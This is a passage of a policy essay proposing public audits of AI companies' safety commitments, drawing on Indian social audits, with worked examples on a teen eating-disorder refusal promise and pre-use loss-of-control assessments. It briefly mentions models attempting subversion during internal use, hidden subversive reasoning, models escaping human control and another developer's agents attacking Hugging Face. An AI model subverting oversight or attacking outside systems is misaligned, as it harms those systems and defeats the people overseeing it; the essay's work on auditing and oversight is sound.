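Ajeya Cotra, a writer on AI risk, objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators do not yet have much to audit against. She points out that companies rarely make precise claims about safety, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An evaluator's verdict is therefore largely a judgement, which other researchers can't examine without the evidence. This makes the redactions at Anthropic more serious than they would be in a financial audit, where the rules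 are well established.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific claims that evaluators can try to disprove. One of the claims Apollo is assessing at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which a single clear log entry could disprove. Another is that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion. This claim is much harder to test because reasoning that nobody can detect will be missing from the evidence.

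Very few people can do this work, too. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, while Anthropic employs thousands. Auditors don't have to watch everything, and one person found several weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in only three weeks. But since they were found so quickly, there are probably more. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That money may help in time, but it will not immediately produce people who understand how these tests go wrong.

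Users of AI products have almost no part in these arrangements. The company and the evaluator agree on the questions, and users can read what the evaluator is allowed to publish. Hugging Face, which is in early discussions with Anthropic about evaluation, may be a partial exception. It would bring the experience of having been attacked by another developer's agents, although it is also a technology company with its own security staff.

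Ordinary users know about harms that an evaluator wouldn't think to look for, even if they wouldn't know what to do with a training log. A researcher could read every record of OpenAI's largest training run without learning that ChatGPT mixes up two stories about Maui. Brundage and colleagues include addiction to AI and self-harm among the risks that auditors should cover, and families who have lived through either could suggest what to ask. Transluce accepts that embedded assessments cannot replace other kinds of public oversight.

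## How a public audit of an AI safety commitment could be run

No AI company appears to have faced a public hearing on whether it kept a safety commitment. The audit proposed below shows how one could, and takes most of its steps from Indian social audits or existing proposals for checking AI. Two invented promises illustrate the steps. In the first, a company says its chatbot will refuse to help anyone under 18 hide an eating disorder from their parents. In the second, the company says it will not use a new model internally until it has assessed the risk of losing control of the model.

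A convener that has no contract with the company, such as a consumer group or a university, would run each audit. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, call an audit "third-party" only if the auditor has no such contract, and warn that contractors may cater to their clients. By that definition, METR's staff at Anthropic are not third-party auditors, because they work under an agreement with the company. But they can see records that a convener can't, so the proposal has the convener write the questions and the verdict, while evaluators inside the company supply some of the evidence.

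### A promise that outsiders can test

The convener first restates the promise as a claim that a test could show to be false. Taken literally, "will refuse" means that a single failure breaks the promise. The company could fairly answer that no filter is perfect, so the convener asks what failure rate it accepts. If the company doesn't reply within two weeks, the convener chooses a rate and publishes it. If the rate is 1%, the claim becomes "In March, in the public app, accounts belonging to 13- to 17-year-olds receive a usable method in fewer than 1% of requests for ways to hide an eating disorder from a parent." Clinicians write down what counts as a usable method before testing starts.

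The convener also publishes in advance what each result would mean. For 300 independent requests, the rule could be:

| Failures in 300 requests | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0 | The evidence supports the statement |
| 1 to 6 | Undecided, so the testers run a second round |
| 7 or more | The evidence refutes the statement |

If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the testers would see no failures about 5% of the time and seven or more about 3% of the time, so either result would be hard to attribute to chance. A chatbot that fails 5% of requests would almost certainly fail at least seven times. One that fails once in 1,000 requests would still have a 26% chance of a result in the undecided range, so the convener should also set the size and limits of the second round beforehand.

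People who have had eating disorders, and their parents, know how such requests sound. *Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, describes a nine-step method used by the Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms. Affected communities help choose the system, the questions and the methods, while auditors contribute technical knowledge. How much community members participate can vary, and in tests with invented accounts they mostly advise. That suits this audit, because nobody in recovery should have to ask a chatbot 300 times how to hide skipped meals. Adults who have recovered could help write the requests, and trained testers would send them.

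The testers then have to get the app to treat them as teenagers. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a California law signed in September 2026 lets chatbot companies either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. A company that checks ages could dismiss a failure by saying that its system had correctly identified the tester as an adult. Testers could avoid this by using phones set up for a 15-year-old, since the age check relies partly on information from the phone's operating system or app store. They would not face this problem if the company gave everyone the protections.

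Evaluators inside the company have a small part in this audit. They can check which model and filters the app was using, and whether the company recognised the test accounts and treated them differently. Staff witnesses could say whether the company already knew about the failures, but the audit can reach a verdict without them or the evaluators.

### Keeping the evidence and collecting users' reports

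For every request, testers save the whole conversation and record the date, app version, location and the account's age setting. These details also help the company fix any faults. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that most ask only for the model's name or leave other details to a free-text box. On the day of the test, the convener gives a third party a digital fingerprint of each file so that anyone can detect later changes. Two people grade each answer independently, and the convener publishes how often they disagreed.

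Ordinary users can send in their own conversations too. Their reports can't give a failure rate, but they may reveal a kind of request that the testers missed. FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built, could handle much of this reporting. It has only six required questions, and a user can download the report without giving a name or leaving a copy on the server. The user can then send it to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. Only three of the 12 existing systems allow anonymous reports.

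A demonstration version exists, and several organisations have agreed to receive reports from it. Its designers tested early versions with security researchers but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. It doesn't prepare reports for particular regulators, so the convener would have to arrange that.

The convener stores contributors' names separately from the evidence and shares them with nobody, including the company. Before testing starts, it asks the company for a safe harbour that protects testers from lawsuits and account closures. If the company refuses, testers should know before they volunteer. Parents or clinicians can speak at the hearing so that children don't have to.

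### Reply, hearing and decision

The company receives the draft findings, with enough transcripts to check them, and has 15 working days to reply. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors but no influence over the conclusions. The company might show, for example, that one phone had reported an adult's age. The convener would remove the results from that phone and publish the company's reply in full. If the company fixes the chatbot during the 15 days, the report should record the March failure and give any later result separately.

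At the hearing, an independent chair reads out each finding, and a parent or clinician explains what the answer could do to a child. A company representative with the authority to make commitments then accepts, disputes or explains the finding. Staff from the Attorney General's office attend, and within 60 days the Attorney General announces whether the office will sue, seek a correction or close the matter, and why. No law requires this deadline, and prosecutors may resist it because they normally avoid discussing investigations. They could at least set a date for finishing their review of the findings.

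According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), Adam's Law would require a company that lets children use its companion chatbot to take reasonable measures from July 2027 to stop it from, among other things, discouraging a child from telling an appropriate adult about a health concern. Seven failures in 300 would be useful evidence that the company's measures were unreasonable, but not proof by themselves. The Attorney General and other public prosecutors could sue, as could a child who suffers actual harm from a violation.

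The law also requires independent child safety audits, and the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury. The Attorney General can obtain a report "for cause" and must keep it confidential. A public audit could provide that cause. Parents still wouldn't see the official report, but the Attorney General could compare it with what the testers found. Mandatory audits seem politically easier when they concern children. The law passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to a California State Senate press release.

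Two months after the decision, the testers repeat the test with requests of similar difficulty that they have kept secret.

### A promise that only insiders can check

The second promise needs more precise terms. "Use" could include testing, and "model" could include each unfinished version that a company saves during training. A workable statement might be: "For every new model that employees or automated systems used between January and June, an authorised person signed a loss-of-control assessment before anyone used the model for work other than that assessment."

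The last few words matter because, if the statement excluded all testing, a company could keep its promise and still have an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a hacking test. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between checking whether a company follows its framework and judging whether the framework is good enough. If the promise is inadequate, the convener should say so at the outset, even if the company turns out to have kept it.

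Homewood and colleagues suggest breaking a broad commitment into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. They also list the kinds of records a reviewer could use. Applied to this promise, their method might produce these questions:

| Question | Where to look | Evidence against the company |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company's list include every new model it used? | Computing logs, staff interviews | A log entry for a model missing from the list |
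| Did the assessment come first? | Signed assessment, access logs | Staff using the model for other work before the signature |
| Did the person approving its use see the result? | Approval emails, request tickets | An approval sent before the assessors had finished |
| Did the assessment cover loss of control? | The assessment and its test results | A report that deals only with other risks |

Suppose the company lists 12 models, and the records for 11 are in order. An assessor signed off the twelfth on 14 March, but the logs show 40 engineers using it from 9 March. The company replies that the engineers were carrying out the assessment. The evaluators can check this by looking at what the engineers asked the model to do. If some of them used it to write ordinary product code, the statement is false.

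Evaluators inside the company do most of this work, and they must choose which records to examine. The company should preserve the originals, and the evaluators should keep digital fingerprints of them. The evaluators should also compare the company's logs with records it doesn't control, such as a cloud provider's bills, in case the list of models is incomplete. Outside testers can't reach an unreleased model, but ordinary users can help decide what the promise should cover, and organisations whose systems a model has attacked can supply their own dated logs.

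Staff are the most likely to know about a missing model, but they have reasons to keep quiet. Homewood and colleagues mention fear of retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, and shared rewards, which could include a rise in the company's value after a release. They recommend anonymous surveys and private interviews. The convener could ask every technical employee whether they had used a model before its assessment, and publish only the totals. If someone names a model, evaluators should look for a log entry that confirms the claim and cite the log instead of the person. The employee would then be harder to identify, and the finding wouldn't depend on one person's memory.

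The right of reply also has to cover confidential information. The company may ask the convener to remove technical details, but not the result for each model. A competitor would learn very little from a result such as "Staff used model L for five days before its assessment." An evaluator presents that result at the hearing, and the full evidence goes to the state in confidence. The retest would cover the models introduced in the following six months, because nobody can now assess model L on time.

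### Who could act on the second audit

New York's law comes closest to providing a sanction. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe in its safety framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and to send the state regular summaries of its assessments of that risk. If a company put the invented promise in its framework and then broke it, New York's Attorney General could seek a penalty. The state could also check whether the summaries matched the dates the evaluators found. If the company had made the promise only in a blog post, the state would have to show that the promise was misleading, which is harder.

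The RAISE Act gives citizens much less power than Adam's Law does. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, ask four questions of any rule on AI: who is affected, what harm it tracks, where a person can complain, and who has authority to correct the problem. They developed these questions by studying how American states govern their own AI systems, but the questions also work for rules on companies. Under Adam's Law, anyone can report a child safety incident to the company, and a harmed child can sue the company. The RAISE Act mainly lets the state see what companies are doing. As under SB 53, the state can ignore a citizen's report, and citizens can't sue.

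### If the company refuses access

If the company doesn't help, the first audit can still continue unless the company blocks the testers' accounts, but the second largely stops when the evaluators ask for records.

The convener can still publish its statement, a list of the records that would show whether it is true, and the date of the refusal. It can also take evidence from staff and from victims outside the company. A dated internal message could refute the statement if it showed engineers using a model for ordinary work before the assessment. But no outside evidence could confirm that the company had assessed every model on time. Without a leak, the correct verdict is "not verified". The convener has no findings to put to the company, so the hearing can deal only with the refusal, and there is nothing to retest.

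A refusal doesn't prove that the company broke its commitment, because companies have other reasons to keep reviewers out, such as security. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The convener should ask for a specific reason and propose an arrangement that addresses it, such as having evaluators read the records on the company's own computers. If the company rejects every arrangement, the security argument becomes less convincing.

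Only the state can force the company to hand over records. Subpoenas may be slow, and California says it got little from OpenAI by subpoena. In Andhra Pradesh, officials who withheld records for 48 hours faced suspension. A comparable rule for AI might treat a company that refused an approved evaluator as having failed to show that it followed its framework. That would require new legislation in both Europe and the United States. Hartmann and colleagues propose amending the EU's AI Act to give researchers and civil society access to data.

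### What does not transfer from villages

Village auditors start with a list of names and can knock on every door. In Meghalaya, a state in north-eastern India that passed its own social audit law in 2017, the rules require auditors to meet every beneficiary in the village. Only the company has a list of its chatbot's users, who live all over the world and mostly don't know one another. A convener can find some of them through schools, patients' groups and trade unions, but it will miss users who don't belong to any such group. The company's executives also don't live among these users, so a hearing will probably shame them less than it would a village official.

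Villagers also testify about what has already happened to them, but nobody can testify about a catastrophe that a skipped assessment might cause next year. An audit of an AI safety commitment can therefore check only whether the company took the precaution it promised. A hearing about dates in a log will draw a smaller crowd than one about stolen wages. It would help to invite people who have already dealt with a loss of control, such as Hugging Face's security staff.

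Unlike a muster roll, a prompt that reliably defeats a chatbot's safeguards may be unsafe to read aloud. The convener can publish the number of failures and a general description of them, and give the exact wording to the company and the state. Some evidence, such as AI-generated sexual images of children, is illegal even to possess. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warn users about this. FLARE-AI includes a question about such material at the start of its form and directs the user to the proper authorities, so that nobody submits it there. A public audit should do the same and leave testing for such images to people with legal permission.

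Finally, no law obliges an AI executive to attend a hearing. Meghalaya's experience suggests that a legal duty wouldn't be enough. Its law requires departments to send a responsible officer or a representative, and its rules call for a report on the action taken within 15 days. But people involved told Seth, Santhosh and colleagues (2023, *Making It Work*) that senior officials usually sent juniors and that follow-up was rare. An officer who missed a deadline had to explain the delay and could at worst face internal disciplinary proceedings. The researchers relied on interviews and did not observe the hearings themselves.

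A state could use its purchasing contracts to make AI companies more likely to attend a public audit. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems. The same contracts could require the company to send someone who can authorise a correction, and let the state withhold payment if nobody comes. This would not affect companies that sell nothing to the state.

### Who would pay

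The first audit needs testers, clinicians and a hearing room, and a charity could probably afford it. The second would cost far more, because evaluators might spend months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues list several ways to pay for AI audits but recommend none of them yet, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. For a public audit, the main choices would be:

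| Who pays | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The company being audited | Can start without a new law | It can favour lenient auditors |
| All large developers, through a levy | No single company controls the money | Needs legislation, and the state may pay late |
| Insurers | They lose money if they misjudge a risk | They may ignore harms they don't insure and keep findings private |
| Business customers | They want reliable products | They may care little about children or internal models |
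| Charitable donors | Can start quickly | Funding may stop, and donors have their own views |

A pooled levy looks like the best way to fund the second audit. The RAISE Act already provides part of the system for collecting one, because it requires large developers to pay shares of the state's cost of administering the law. That money is for running the state's own system, so New York would probably have to change the law before using it for public audits. The levy could be a tiny share of revenue. At 0.01%, a company with revenue of $500 million would pay $50,000 a year, and one with revenue of $50 billion would pay $5 million.

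A legal levy doesn't guarantee that auditors receive the money. Meghalaya's law reserves at least 0.5% for social audits, but a member of the audit agency's staff told Seth and colleagues that this did not happen. For three years the agency received only the first instalment of its funding and borrowed from the state government to keep going. The state made the payments more regular in January 2023. An AI audit fund should therefore collect its money before the year begins and hold it in an account that neither the companies nor the office under pressure from them can freeze. To avoid the problem found in Gujarat, the fund should assign evaluators at random from a qualified list and pay them the same whatever they find.

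The fund should also pay the people who aren't professional auditors. In Meghalaya, village auditors said their pay didn't cover the cost of getting to the villages. If a parent takes two days off work to help write test requests and speak at a hearing, the fund should cover her lost wages and train fare. Otherwise, only parents who can afford to take part will do so.
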